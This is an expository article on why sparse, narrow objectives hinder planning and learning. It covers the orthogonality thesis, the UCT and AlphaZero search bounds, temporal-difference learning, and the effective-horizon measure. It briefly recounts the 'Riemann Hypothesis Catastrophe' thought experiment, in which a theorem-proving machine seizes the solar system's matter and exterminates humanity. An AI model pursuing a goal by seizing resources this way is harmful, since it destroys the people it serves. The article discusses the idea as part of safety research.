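# Sparse and narrow objectives as a barrier to competent planning

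## What is a goal slot, and what makes an objective sparse or narrow?

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a system that uses a model of the world to predict the results of possible actions, then picks the actions whose predicted results score best. A utility function, also called an objective, assigns each outcome a numerical score. Writers on the subject often picture the planner as a general machine with an interchangeable goal, which could run a steelworks with one utility function and prove theorems with another.

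Researchers call an objective sparse when its score doesn't show which failed attempts came closest to success. For example, suppose a complete and correct proof scores 1 and everything else scores 0. Every attempt then earns the same score until one is a complete and correct proof. A planner with a sparse objective may have an excellent model of the world and still have nothing to guide its search. This might make a powerful agent with one such goal impossible to build in practice, or it might only make the agent expensive. Which is true depends on how search and learning work, and it matters for the orthogonality thesis, a much-cited claim about possible minds.

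### The parts of a planner

A typical planner has four parts. The world model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. The search procedure strings actions together into candidate plans and uses the world model to predict where each one leads. The utility function scores the state a plan ends in. The heuristic, or value function, estimates how promising a state is, so the search can drop plans that look bad and spend its time on the rest. In a program that plays a board game, the rules serve as the world model, and the utility function scores the outcome as a win, draw or loss. Such programs have differed most in their heuristics. Engineers wrote the heuristic for the chess machine Deep Blue by hand, using piece counts and positional features, while the Go program AlphaGo used a neural network that had learned to judge positions.

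The cleanest specimen of an interchangeable goal is AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined. Without its mathematics, an agent of that kind is a loop of a few lines:

```
repeat forever:
    state = update(state, read_sensors())
    for plan in all_action_sequences(length = n):
        future = world_model(state, plan)
        score[plan] = utility(future)
    carry out the first action of the best-scoring plan
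```

The goal slot is the part of a planner that holds its utility function, which a designer could, in principle, replace without changing the rest. The function `utility` determines everything the agent pursues. If a programmer replaces a function that counts paperclips with one that counts staples, the other lines stay the same, and the agent predicts and compares as well as before.

The loop contains no heuristic, because it tries every plan. With b possible actions at each step, there are bⁿ plans of length n, so ten actions over twenty steps give 10²⁰ plans. Armstrong notes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that AIXI is incomputable and its computable relatives need enormous resources, though all of them work with whatever reward signal a designer plugs in. A planner that has to run on real hardware needs a heuristic to estimate which plans are promising, and that estimate is specific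 to one objective. In chess, a count of pieces is a good guide to winning but a bad guide to losing in as few moves as possible. When a designer puts a new goal in the slot, the world model stays valid but the heuristic no longer fits. A practical planner therefore usually holds its goal in the heuristic as well as the slot.

The slot also restricts what can go into it. Strictly speaking, AIXI scores its sensory input, which includes a reward signal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference article that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky edited with others, points out that the computable variant AIXI-tl can pursue only direct functions of its sensory data, and that nobody could easily rework it to pursue massive diamonds in the world. An agent that scores what its cameras show has a reason to keep looking at its paperclips, since clips out of view don't count. An agent that scores its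 internal picture of the world avoids this problem, but someone then has to write a function that reads the picture correctly, even after the agent has learned more and reorganised it.

These are difficulties in writing a utility function down, whereas sparsity is a difficulty in finding outcomes that score well. For example, a few lines are enough to define a win in Go, but programmers needed decades to produce a program that could beat the best human players.

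### What the orthogonality thesis covers

In a 2012 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated the thesis that nearly any level of intelligence can, in principle, be combined with nearly any final goal. It counters the expectation that a sufficiently intelligent machine will work out what is right and then do it.

Arbital splits the orthogonality thesis into a weak and a strong form. Under the weak form, some possible agent optimises for paperclips, because making paperclips is a tractable goal. Under the strong form, that agent need not be inefficient, convoluted or defective in its reasoning about itself, and creating an intelligent agent to pursue a given goal involves no extra difficulty "above and beyond the computational tractability of that goal".

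A thought experiment explains this proviso. If aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble estimating how many paperclips a given policy would yield, or finding a policy with a high yield. The argument is that if people could find ways to get a high score when paid, an agent that pursues the score for its own sake can do at least as well. A counterexample would be a goal that people could pursue competently for pay but that no agent could pursue competently for its own sake. Arbital's definition of tractability here covers only the search for outward actions that achieve outward results. If an agent had special trouble keeping its goal stable, or designing successors with the same goal, that would fall outside the proviso and be evidence against the thesis.

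The proviso matters a great deal for sparse objectives. If a goal is hard because the score stays flat until the very end, that hardness is part of the search problem, which the strong form already allows for. A goal that is hard for everyone therefore does not refute the thesis. But the comparison with paid humans omits that the humans were already competent when the aliens made their offer. They had learned to plan, read and calculate while pursuing many other aims, most of which rewarded small steps. The thesis compares finished agents, and does not address whether a builder could produce equal competence in an agent that never had any aim except the rare one.

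Defenders of the orthogonality thesis are fairly open about this limit. Arbital phrases the thesis as "there exists at least one possible agent such that", where the agent can come from anywhere in the design space. It explicitly does not claim that the thesis holds for every architecture or every way of constructing agents, and it gives AIXI-tl as an example of an architecture that does not accept every goal. Arbital lists as a separate refinement the claim that at least one humanly feasible method of development leaves the choice of utility function free.

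Armstrong, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, likewise separates agents that can exist from agents that people could build, and he grants that his arguments do not prove the thesis for the latter. To argue that a capable agent with some goal G can exist, he imagines a designer with AIXI-like powers and the same goal, which designs a limited agent to pursue G in the real world. If the designer would succeed, the limited agent can exist, even though the designer cannot. Anyone who denies this for some G must hold that no pattern of reinforcement learning (training by reward) could ever yield a capable agent with that goal, and that a human society with a million years and vast resources would also fail to build one.

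Someone can worry about sparsity without believing those extraordinary things. The worry concerns one pattern of training, in which the bare objective supplies all the reward and the budget is well short of a million years. So Armstrong's argument can be sound without refuting this worry.

His exceptions don't resolve it either. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as a wish to be less efficient, and goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, for example because it would need twenty years each time it checked what its goal was. Sparse goals can easily avoid both exceptions. For example, "Prove the Riemann hypothesis" fits on one line, and a computer can check a formal proof.

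The argument for buildable agents is short when a design has an explicit goal slot. *General purpose intelligence*, the earlier draft of Armstrong's paper, describes the utility function as "packaged neatly and separately from the intelligence module", so a designer need only replace it. Armstrong concedes that neural networks, evolved programs and humans lack such a package, and he offers substitutes. In one, a monitor measures progress towards the goal and punishes or erases the rest of the system when it finds none. This assumes that progress is measurable, but with a sparse objective the monitor has nothing to measure until the end, so success depends on whatever competence the rest of the system already had.

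Arbital's editors never wrote the passage that would come closest to this problem. The page has a reminder in its place, under the heading "Pragmatic issues", that some utility functions "might be much harder to build and test than others". The reminder mentions Yudkowsky's concern that realistic goals for a first general AI must consist of elements simple enough to learn, and alignment researcher Paul Christiano's concern that it may be possible to build only goals defined on sensory data. Neither is quite the concern about sparsity. The copy of Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* that the AI Alignment Forum (a discussion site for researchers) dates to February 2025 does not include the reminder.

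The idea of freely choosing a goal is also ambiguous. *Orthogonality is expensive*, an essay on how separable goals and intelligence are in practice, distinguishes orthogonality in design, where someone can build a system for any given goal, from orthogonality at run time, where a working system can switch between arbitrary goals. A goal slot provides the run-time kind. The orthogonality thesis requires only the design-time kind, as a commenter on the essay objected, and Armstrong also declines to argue that goals can vary within one agent over time. Two networks trained from scratch for different goals would both be evidence for the thesis even if neither could adopt the other's goal.

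Being able to change the goal at run time matters for sparse objectives because a builder could make the planner competent with an easier goal in the slot, then swap in the sparse one. This works only if it is practical to keep the planner and the goal separate.

### Sparse, narrow, graded, indifferent

A sparse objective gives the same score in every state except those the agent rarely reaches. In symbols, U(s) = c for every state s outside some set R, and the agent's ordinary behaviour almost never leads into R. If each attempt has an independent chance p of landing in R, the agent needs 1/p attempts on average to reach it, or a million when p = 10⁻⁶. Sparsity therefore depends on the agent as well as the objective. A player who moves at random almost never checkmates a competent opponent, while a grandmaster with the same objective does so routinely.

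A graded objective has a score that rises step by step with partial progress. A narrow objective depends on very few features of the world. It can be either sparse or graded, because narrowness describes the inputs to the utility function, while sparsity describes how often its output changes.

Indifference is a property of agents. An indifferent single-goal optimiser pursues one objective and values everything else only as a means to it. A mathematician who devotes her career to one theorem has a narrow and sparse objective, but she is not indifferent, since she also cares about other things, such as her children. A planner with a narrow function in its only goal slot has no other aims. Anything the function omits can affect the ranking of plans only through its effect on something the function includes.

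Three examples show how these properties come apart.

Making as many paperclips as possible is the standard example of a narrow goal, because success is measured by a single number. The goal is also graded, since anyone with a piece of wire can bend a first clip within a minute, and each further clip raises the score by one. The score can stay flat for long periods, such as a year spent building a factory, but by then the agent has already received some feedback and learned what wire can be used for.

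Proving the Riemann hypothesis is a narrow and sparse objective. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, and much of what mathematicians would like to know about the spacing of the prime numbers depends on it. Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* treats the problem as still open and the prize as still available. If the objective scores 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise, a long proof with one faulty step scores 0, the same as a blank page. A formal proof a million characters long, written in an alphabet of a hundred symbols, is one of 10²,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of that length.

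The example entered discussions of AI as a story about danger. In *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a short entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a machine tasked with proving the hypothesis converts the matter of the solar system into computing hardware, exterminating humanity in the process. The entry tentatively traces the idea, in slightly different phrasing, to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. In an account on Longterm Wiki, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, whose doctoral committee Minsky chaired, recalls him remarking around 1990 that turning the resources of the universe into computers is a potential subgoal of a machine that tries to play perfect chess. The attribution is therefore plausible, though the evidence is second-hand. The story illustrates what a capable agent might do with a sparse goal, but it assumes the machine can already tell that more computers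 would help and doesn't explain how it became that capable.

The last example, from Arbital, is the goal of making the SHA-512 hash of a digitised description of the universe's quantum state equal zero as often as possible. SHA-512 is a standard function that turns any data into a 512-bit hash, and cryptographers designed it so that a small change in the data gives an unrelated hash. The chance that a given state of the world has a hash of zero is about 1 in 10¹⁵⁴. Testing a trillion states a second for each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, for thirty billion years, would cover about 10¹¹⁰ states, which is too few by a factor of 10⁴⁴. This goal is sparse but, unlike the other two, not narrow, because every particle affects the hash.

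| Objective | What the score depends on | How the score behaves | What well-paid humans could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | One count (narrow) | Graded: the first clip takes a minute | Succeed at once, then improve |
| Prove the Riemann hypothesis | Whether one text is a valid proof (narrow) | Sparse | Work on it with some sense of direction |
| Force the SHA-512 hash of the world's state to zero | Everything (broad) | Sparse | Nothing useful |

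The Riemann goal and the hash goal both have a flat score, but they differ in what else can guide the search. Number theory has lemmas, special cases and neighbouring theorems, and a mathematician can tell a promising idea from a hopeless one long before a proof exists. The hash function is designed to give no such intermediate results or signs of progress.

An agent could have the hash goal. Armstrong observes that even a logically impossible task, such as disproving a basic rule of classical logic from within classical logic, can be a goal. But the hash goal fails the test of the paid humans, so the strong form of the thesis does not guarantee that an agent could pursue it competently. It is uncertain whether the Riemann goal passes this test, because nobody knows how much work a proof would take. The hopelessness of the hash goal does not show that sparse goals in general are hopeless.

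### Slower to build and harder to build

A sparse objective may well increase the compute, time or engineering needed to build a capable agent. It matters whether this makes the agent slower to build or harder to build. The agent is slower to build if a builder can still supply the extra resources and get the same agent. It is harder to build if the resources needed grow beyond what any builder could supply, or if every known way round the obstacle changes what the agent pursues.

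Suppose that a training method needs five times as much computing for a sparse objective as for a graded one. The builder can pay for the extra computing or wait for prices to fall. Suppose instead that the method needs ten times as much computing for each further step between the agent's ordinary behaviour and its first success. Twelve more steps would then require a trillion times as much computing, and cheaper hardware would let the builder cover only one or two of them.

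The clause about what the agent pursues concerns which agent the builder ends up with, not the resources needed to build it. A builder might train a theorem-proving agent by rewarding useful lemmas, and the finished agent might collect lemmas for their own sake. That agent may be very capable and may even have taken few resources to build, but it is not the agent the builder set out to make, which would care only about a single proof.

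An exchange in the comments on the Arbital article shows that whether the thesis counts as true can depend on how large an efficiency loss it allows. Yudkowsky suggested that it would count as true if a paperclip maximiser could be, for example, 95 per cent as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equivalent resources. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, on which the maximiser's relative efficiency approaches 100 per cent as systems grow more sophisticated. He also remarked that the only robust argument for the thesis is the one from unbounded agents, and that it has no bearing on efficiency. That seems right, and it is especially relevant here because an unbounded agent tries every plan and so doesn't need heuristics.

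Christiano did not think a small loss mattered much. In his toy model of a race between two projects, a 5 per cent productivity handicap lowers the weaker project's chance of winning from 50 per cent to about 48. He worried more that people would use sloppy arguments to conclude that one approach to AI is 10 per cent as effective as another when the true figure is 0.0001 per cent. A method that is 10 per cent as effective needs ten times the resources, and its users are slower. At 0.0001 per cent, it needs a million times the resources, which some builders could supply for a small system but nobody could supply for a large one. If the percentage keeps falling as tasks get longer, the agent is harder to build in the full sense.

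A judgment that an objective is "harder" rather than "slower" can change, because it depends on the workarounds known at the time. Arbital makes a parallel point about agents that reason about their own successors. As of early 2017, the most advanced mathematical descriptions of such agents needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the propositions they considered. Arbital warns that anyone who claims no efficient version can exist for a particular goal may have to retreat from that claim as people invent better algorithms. Similarly, a sparse objective judged "harder" becomes "slower" if someone finds a computationally feasible method that leaves the objective intact.

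## Why do search and learned heuristics both fail when only rare states score?

### A tree with one rewarded leaf

Suppose a planner chooses among four actions at each of fifteen steps. Its possible plans form a tree, with the starting state at the root and a leaf at the end of each complete plan. One leaf scores 1 and all the others score 0. The planner has a perfect world model, so it can predict exactly where any plan leads, but it learns a leaf's score only by evaluating that leaf.

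The tree has 4¹⁵ leaves, about 1.07 billion. A computer that evaluates a billion leaves a second searches them all in about a second, so brute force still works at this depth. At depth 30 there are about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ leaves, and the same computer takes about 36 years. At depth 45 it takes 39 billion years. Each extra step multiplies the work by four, so a computer a thousand times faster lets the planner search only five steps deeper.

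Suppose instead that the planner could recognise each correct step as soon as it tried it. It would then test at most four actions per step, for a maximum of 60 evaluations at depth 15 and 120 at depth 30. The tree and the winning plan are the same as before, and the only difference is that the planner can detect partial progress.

No search order avoids exponential time in the worst case if the rewarded leaf could be anywhere. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, prove this for reinforcement learning in deterministic environments with A actions and T steps. Some algorithm can solve every such environment, with at least an even chance of success, within T⌈Aᵀ/2⌉ time steps, but every algorithm needs at least T(⌈Aᵀ/2⌉ − 1) in some environment. Their proof uses a tree of this kind, with one rewarded sequence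 of actions. For four actions and fifteen steps, both bounds are about 8 billion time steps. The argument assumes that only the score carries information about where the leaf is.

### Monte Carlo tree search with nothing but zeros

Most modern planners don't check leaves in a fixed order. Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods that AlphaGo belongs to, samples plans and uses the results to decide where to sample next. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *The Second Type of Uncertainty in Monte Carlo Tree Search*, describe four steps, which the planner repeats until its time runs out:

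1. Selection: starting from the root, the planner moves down through the part of the tree it has already stored. At each state it takes the action that a formula ranks highest.
2. Expansion: when it comes to an action it has never tried, it adds the resulting state to the stored tree.
3. Rollout: from the new state it continues to the end, often with random actions, and adds up the score. Programs with a trained value network usually use the network's estimate instead.
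4. Backup: it adds the result to the running total of every action on the path and raises each action's visit count by one.

The best-known version is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". As Feldman and Domshlak (2013), in *Monte-Carlo Planning*, set it out, UCT first tries every untried action in a state. After that, it takes the action a with the highest value of

```
Q(s,a) + c · √( ln n(s) / n(s,a) )
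```

Here Q(s,a) is the average score of all attempts that took action a in state s, n(s) is the number of visits to s, n(s,a) is the number of times the planner took a in s, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus that shrinks as the planner tries an action more often.

In the one-leaf tree, almost every attempt scores 0, so Q is 0 for all four actions. Since c and ln n(s) are also the same for all four, the formula gives the highest value to the least-visited action, the one with the smallest n(s,a). The same happens at every state below, so the visit counts stay nearly equal and the stored tree grows one layer at a time.

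After a million rounds, the planner has stored the first nine layers and about 60 per cent of the tenth, but it has learned nothing about where to look. Each rollout is still a random guess at a leaf, so a million rounds have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including a success. Because random rollouts can repeat leaves, the planner needs 1.07 billion of them on average to find a success, about twice as many as if it had checked the leaves in order.

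Even a success makes little difference to the averages. If it comes after a billion rounds, the planner has already tried the correct first action about 250 million times. One success raises that action's Q to 4 × 10⁻⁹, while the bonus term (with c = 1) is about 3 × 10⁻⁴. Under the formula, the action gets roughly 7,000 visits on top of the 250 million. In a deterministic world, the planner can avoid this problem by storing the winning plan. If chance affects the results, a plan that worked once may not work again, so the planner has to rely on averages.

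Part of the problem comes from UCT rather than from the sparse score. Moerland and colleagues test a task called the Chain, in which one action at each state ends the attempt with a score of 0 and the other moves one step along. Reaching the far end scores 1. A chain of length N has only N + 1 complete plans, so exhaustive search takes time proportional to N. Monte Carlo tree search takes time proportional to 2ᴺ because both actions return 0 at first, so the planner divides its attempts between them at each state. In the experiments, standard Monte Carlo tree search learned a chain of length 10 but made no progress at lengths 25, 50 and 100, even with larger budgets.

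Moerland and colleagues fixed this by having the planner estimate how much of the tree below each action is unexplored, and reduce the bonus for actions with little left to explore. The modified planner solved the long chains because the Chain is full of dead ends, which a planner can detect without any reward. In the four-action tree, every plan runs to full length and the four branches below any state are the same size. The fix can keep the planner from repeating plans there, but it provides no basis for choosing one branch over another.

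### What a learned prior changes

AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, uses a different bonus. In Niu, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *LightZero*, a benchmark of tree-search programs, the selection rule multiplies the bonus by a prior: the probability that a trained network gives to each action before the search begins. Leaving out a factor that grows very slowly, the planner takes the action with the highest value of

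```
Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √n(s) / (1 + n(s,a))
```

When every Q is 0, the planner takes the action with the largest P/(1 + n), so over time it visits actions in proportion to the prior rather than evenly.

A good prior can make the one-leaf tree easy. If the network gives probability p to the correct action at every step, a rollout that draws its actions from the prior reaches the rewarded leaf with probability p¹⁵. The average number of rollouts is the inverse of that:

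| Probability on the correct action | Rollouts at depth 15 | Rollouts at depth 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (worse than chance) | 10¹⁵ | 10³⁰ |
| 0.25 (no information) | 1.07 billion | 1.15 × 10¹⁸ |
| 0.5 | 32,768 | 1.07 billion |
| 0.9 | 5 | 24 |

*Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) also has a cost term of this form, for a search method that uses a policy to decide which states to expand. The term divides by the probability that the policy gives to the path. With two actions, depth D and an uninformative policy, it equals 2ᴰ⁺¹ − 1, the number of states in the whole tree.

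AlphaZero-style programs learn their prior by training a network to match the visit counts from their own searches. This works when the search has found some actions to be better than others, because the counts then contain information the prior lacked. When all scores are zero, the counts follow the prior, so the network learns to output what it already outputs. Settings that exaggerate the most-visited action would make the prior more confident but no more likely to be right. A useful prior for a sparse goal must therefore come from another source, such as the human game records that AlphaGo learned from.

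### Misleading scores can be worse than flat ones

The most extreme known results about UCT concern scores that lead the search away from the best leaf. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, study a tree with two actions per step, where one action stays on the path to the best leaf and the other leaves it. If the depth is 20, leaving at the first step scores 0.95, leaving at the second scores 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last step. Only the plan that never leaves the path scores 1. Each correct step therefore leads to lower scores until the search reaches the best leaf.

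UCT spends nearly all its attempts on the early exits. In the conference version of the paper, Coquelin and Munos give a lower bound of exp(exp(…exp(1)…)) on the number of attempts before it first finds the best leaf, with D − 1 nested exponentials for a tree of depth D. In *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, Orseau and Munos (2024) found an oversight in the proof for scores between 0 and 1. Their repaired bound has ⌊D − 3 log₂ D − 3⌋ nested exponentials, which still grows in proportion to the depth. At depth 20 there are four, which already gives a number too large to write out in digits, even though the full tree has only about a million leaves.

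Orseau and Munos also prove a bound for AlphaGo's selection rule, assuming a uniform prior and values that are plain averages. The number of attempts is at least 2 to the power 2ᵏ, where k = ⌊D − 1 − 2 log₂(cD)⌋ and c is the exploration constant. For D = 20 and c = 2, this gives 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. (They give 2²⁰⁴⁸ for this case, apparently because they used natural logarithms instead of base 2.) These bounds don't show that a trained AlphaZero would fail, because training could change both the prior and the values.

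The bounds also depend on the planner revisiting leaves it has already scored. Orseau and Munos point out that, in a finite deterministic tree, the bounds don't apply to a planner that never revisits a finished leaf. UCT's performance therefore isn't a fair measure of how hard these trees are.

Partial credit helps a planner only if it tends to guide the search towards the goal. On the one-leaf tree, where the score is flat, UCT does about as badly as random guessing and takes time exponential in the depth. It can do far worse when a graded score is misleading.

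Coquelin and Munos propose several fixes. One treats every leaf as a separate option, which avoids the nested exponentials, but the search effort still grows like 2ᴰ. Another saves time by discarding whole branches after a few samples, assuming that leaves in the same branch have similar scores. The one-leaf tree violates that assumption as badly as possible, since the three leaves next to the winning one all score 0, so a few poor samples from a branch are no reason to discard it.

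### Why the heuristic stays empty

A planner can also try to learn a heuristic from experience. The usual method is temporal-difference learning, which moves the estimate for each state towards the reward the planner just received plus its estimate for the next state:

```
V(s) ← V(s) + α · [ r + γ · V(s′) − V(s) ]
```

V is the heuristic, s′ is the next state, r is the reward, α sets the size of the correction, and γ discounts later rewards. If every reward so far is 0 and every estimate starts at 0, the bracket equals 0 + γ·0 − 0 = 0. The update then leaves V(s) unchanged however many times the planner repeats it, so the all-zero estimates are a fixed point. Q-value iteration, the related update that Laidlaw and colleagues use, replaces each estimate with the reward plus the best estimate at the next state, so it also leaves the estimates at 0.

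Neural networks start with small random outputs, so at first a network scores some states higher than others. These differences are noise, and training on failed attempts tends to remove them. The resulting heuristic predicts 0 for every state, which fits the data perfectly because every attempt scored 0. An engineer who looked only at the prediction error would think training had gone well. Developers can similarly get no useful signal from a language model that never solves its training tasks.

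After the first success, the fixed point no longer holds, and the learner needs fewer attempts to learn the rest. Suppose it takes random actions in the fifteen-step tree and updates one step at a time. The first success raises only the estimate for the last correct action. To move the reward back one more step, the learner has to take the first fourteen correct actions again, which happens once in 268 million attempts. The next step back requires thirteen correct actions, and each later step requires one fewer. In total, the learner needs about 358 million further attempts, compared with 1.07 billion for the first success. A program that stores the successful attempt and replays it backwards can spread the reward in one pass, but it still has to wait for the first success.

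A learner can find the reward sooner if it can start close to the goal. In *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons* (2024), the training data come from grid worlds that reward only reaching a single goal. To label a state with a good action, the procedure tries each action and follows it with random moves for a limited number of steps. If no action leads to the goal in that time, it drops the state and samples another. In the four-action tree, a random rollout from a state six steps before the rewarded leaf succeeds once in 4,096 tries, so starting near the leaf would work. But the builder must be able to place the learner in such states, which is possible in a simulator and often impossible elsewhere. For an unproved theorem, for example, nobody knows which states are six steps from the end.

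Search and learning therefore fail together, because in a large tree search needs a heuristic to find its first success, and the heuristic contains no information until search has found one. Improving only one of them doesn't help much, since a larger network trained on zeros still outputs zeros and a faster search reaches only a few steps deeper.

### Why Go and chess escape

Go and chess also score only at the end, yet programs have learned to play both games using only the rules and the results of games. This is possible partly because a late score isn't necessarily sparse.

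In a variant of the fifteen-step tree, one action is correct at each step, and the leaf's score is the number of correct actions in the plan. The planner still receives no score until the end. If it takes the correct first action and then acts at random, it scores 4.5 on average, because it gets a quarter of the other fourteen steps right. If it takes a wrong first action, it averages 3.5. The random steps add noise with a standard deviation of about 1.6, so fifty rollouts for each action will usually reveal the correct one. Repeating this at all fifteen steps takes 3,000 rollouts instead of a billion. Laidlaw and colleagues make the general claim that when every correct action earns a point, moving all the points to the end of the episode doesn't make the problem much harder.

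Go and chess resemble this changed tree more than the original. Every finished game is a win, a loss or a draw, so even random play produces a mixture of results. AlphaZero's network learns to predict the final result from each position in a game, so one game supplies a label for every position in it. From a few thousand clumsy games of chess, a network can learn that the side with more pieces tends to win. That makes the next searches slightly better and the next games less clumsy, so the network can learn finer distinctions from them.

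An attempt that is equally likely to win or lose gives the planner one bit of information. An attempt at the one-leaf tree gives it about 3 × 10⁻⁸ bits on average, because the planner can predict almost with certainty that the attempt will fail.

In self-play, a program's opponent is always about as strong as the program itself, so wins and losses both remain common as it improves. Against a far stronger opponent, a beginner would rarely win, so winning would be a sparse objective. The objective of winning never changes during self-play, but it starts out easy and gets harder as fast as the program learns. Proving the Riemann hypothesis does not start out easy in this way, because there is no opponent that could begin weak.

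In Niu and colleagues' benchmark, tree search also did well on board games but badly on MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds where an agent must complete tasks such as finding a key and opening a door. They attribute the difference to how attempts end. In a board game, the search can always reach a final state with a definite result, while in MiniGrid it may wander until the episode hits its time limit.

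That is probably only part of the answer. In the Chain, every attempt reaches a definite end, but ordinary tree search still fails because almost every end scores the same. Attempts need to end with different scores often enough to compare them.

In the MiniGrid experiments, more search did not solve the problem. Niu and colleagues used two of the harder layouts, one with a locked door and one with four connected rooms. The agent failed with the standard settings, and doubling the number of simulations per move did not significantly improve its performance. Making its choices more random gave uneven results. The most efficient approach was to give the agent a bonus reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, a form of exploration that doesn't depend on the goal.

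### Measuring when an objective is too sparse

Worst-case bounds are a poor guide to which problems are too sparse in practice. Feldman and Domshlak compared UCT with BRUE, an algorithm with much better guarantees, on five kinds of problem from a 2011 planning competition. UCT usually did better with only a few seconds per decision. A cruder method, which rated each first action by the average score of random play afterwards, did surprisingly well on many of the problems.

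Laidlaw and colleagues turn this crude method into a measure of difficulty. Their algorithm, GORP ("greedy over random policy"), builds a plan one step at a time. At each step, it tries every sequence of the next k actions and follows each with m random rollouts. It then commits to the first action of the sequence with the best average score. With A actions and T steps, this takes T²Aᵏm time steps, or equivalently T²A^(k + log_A m).

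The effective horizon H is the smallest value of k + log_A m with which GORP finds the best plan at least half the time. It is roughly how many steps ahead an algorithm must search exhaustively before it can rely on random rollouts. GORP then needs T²Aᴴ sampled timesteps, whereas the worst case grows with Aᵀ.

When only one leaf of the fifteen-step tree scores and k = 1, one in 4¹⁴ random rollouts succeeds after the correct first action, and none succeed after a wrong one. GORP therefore needs about 4¹⁴ rollouts for each action, and the effective horizon H is about 1 + 14 = 15, the full depth of the tree. When the score counts correct steps instead, fifty rollouts for each action are enough, and H is about 1 + log₄ 50, or 3.8. At depth 30, H is about 30 with one scoring leaf but only about 4.3 when the score counts correct steps.

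This distinguishes more exactly between tasks that are merely slower and tasks that are harder. As tasks get longer, the work required grows only with the square of their length if H stays roughly constant, but exponentially if H grows with the length.

To test the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues assembled BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 deterministic environments, of which 67 are based on Atari games, 55 on levels of the Procgen games and 33 on MiniGrid. They shortened some tasks so they could list every reachable state, and task lengths range from 10 to 200 steps. They trained two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, for five million time steps on each environment. PPO found the best policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117.

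In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent can act perfectly by always taking the action that would score best if all its later actions were random. PPO solved 80 of these 104 environments, but only 15 of the other 51. The one-leaf tree has the same property, since random play can succeed only after the correct first action. But that action's advantage is only 4⁻¹⁴, far too small to detect with a practical number of rollouts. The definition of H therefore has to include the number of rollouts as well as the depth of the search.

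Among the environments that PPO solved, the bound based on H had a rank correlation of 0.81 with PPO's training time. For DQN, the correlation was 0.74. The worst-case bound had correlations of only 0.24 and 0.15. The bound based on H was typically off by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN, which is close for this kind of bound. In the first fifty steps of the Atari game Freeway, H is at most 10.2. The worst-case bound is about 10²⁵ time steps, but both algorithms needed fewer than 1.5 million.

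H also predicted with 86 per cent accuracy whether each algorithm would succeed at all. For PPO, that is a clear improvement on always guessing "success", which would be right 61 per cent of the time. The gain is smaller for DQN, where the same guess would be right 75 per cent of the time and two older measures reached 85 per cent. The accuracy figures also use the cut-off that worked best on these same environments, so they are somewhat inflated.

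A follow-up paper, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), extends the measure to environments with chance. The researchers altered the BRIDGE environments so that the agent had a 25 per cent chance of repeating its previous action at each step. They tested SQIRL, an algorithm that explores purely at random and trains a neural network on what it finds. SQIRL succeeded in 85 per cent of the cases where PPO and DQN both succeeded, and in none of the cases where both failed. This fits the view that much of deep reinforcement learning works because random behaviour already finds useful differences in score, and that it fails when random behaviour doesn't find them.

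Like sparsity, the effective horizon depends on the learner as well as the objective. GORP can use any starting policy for its rollouts, and a better policy lowers H. If the learner takes the correct action half the time, the one-leaf tree of depth 15 has an effective horizon of about 8. If it does so nine times in ten, the horizon is about 2. But for the learner that is right half the time, the horizon still grows by half a step for every step added to the task, so the better policy only delays the exponential growth.

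H is hard to use on the objectives that matter most here. Computing it exactly requires a table of every state and action, which nobody could make for mathematical research. Laidlaw and colleagues also acknowledge that H leaves out generalisation, the ability to reuse an action that worked in similar states. A mathematician's sense of which ideas are promising depends heavily on that ability. For a random typist, the effective horizon of the Riemann hypothesis is close to the length of the proof. It could be much shorter for a trained mathematician, but there is no known way to calculate how much shorter.

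## Can a planner derive guidance from the description of its goal?

Search takes exponential time on the one-leaf tree because the planner gets information about the goal only by scoring finished plans. In many problems, it can also break down a description of the goal and use the parts to guide its search, even if the objective scores 0 until the very end. This is the strongest technical reply to the worry about sparsity, and working planning software has used this approach for decades.

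### Declared goals and black-box tests

A declared goal is a list of conditions written in the same terms as the planner's world model, such as "the parcel is in the village". A black-box goal is a test that returns yes or no for a finished outcome, and the planner can't see inside it.

A declared goal and a utility function can express the same sparse objective. In *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, Haddawy and Hanks (1998) explain that maximising the probability of meeting a declared goal is equivalent to maximising expected utility only if the utility function has two values, a high one when the goal holds at the end and a low one otherwise. A declared goal is therefore all-or-nothing, like the objective of proving a theorem.

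A goal stated as a condition can guide a planner before it has a complete plan. If the goal is "the parcel is in the village", the planner can look up which actions have that effect and find only one, unloading the parcel in the village. That action requires the parcel to be in the van and the van to be in the village, so the planner now has two conditions to achieve first. Haddawy and Hanks point out that a planner has to generate and test if it has only a black box that reports which of two outcomes is better. It proposes two complete plans, works out their outcomes, discards the worse plan and starts again, with no guidance on how to repair the one it kept.

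Classical planning, the branch of AI that searches for action sequences in a symbolic world model, has mostly used declared goals. Haddawy and Hanks surveyed three planning conferences from the 1990s and found 67 papers that presented an algorithm and defined success clearly enough to classify. In 55 of them, a plan either met the goal or failed. Such goals are often sparse objectives, and many of the field's planners performed well on them.

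### Solving an easier problem first

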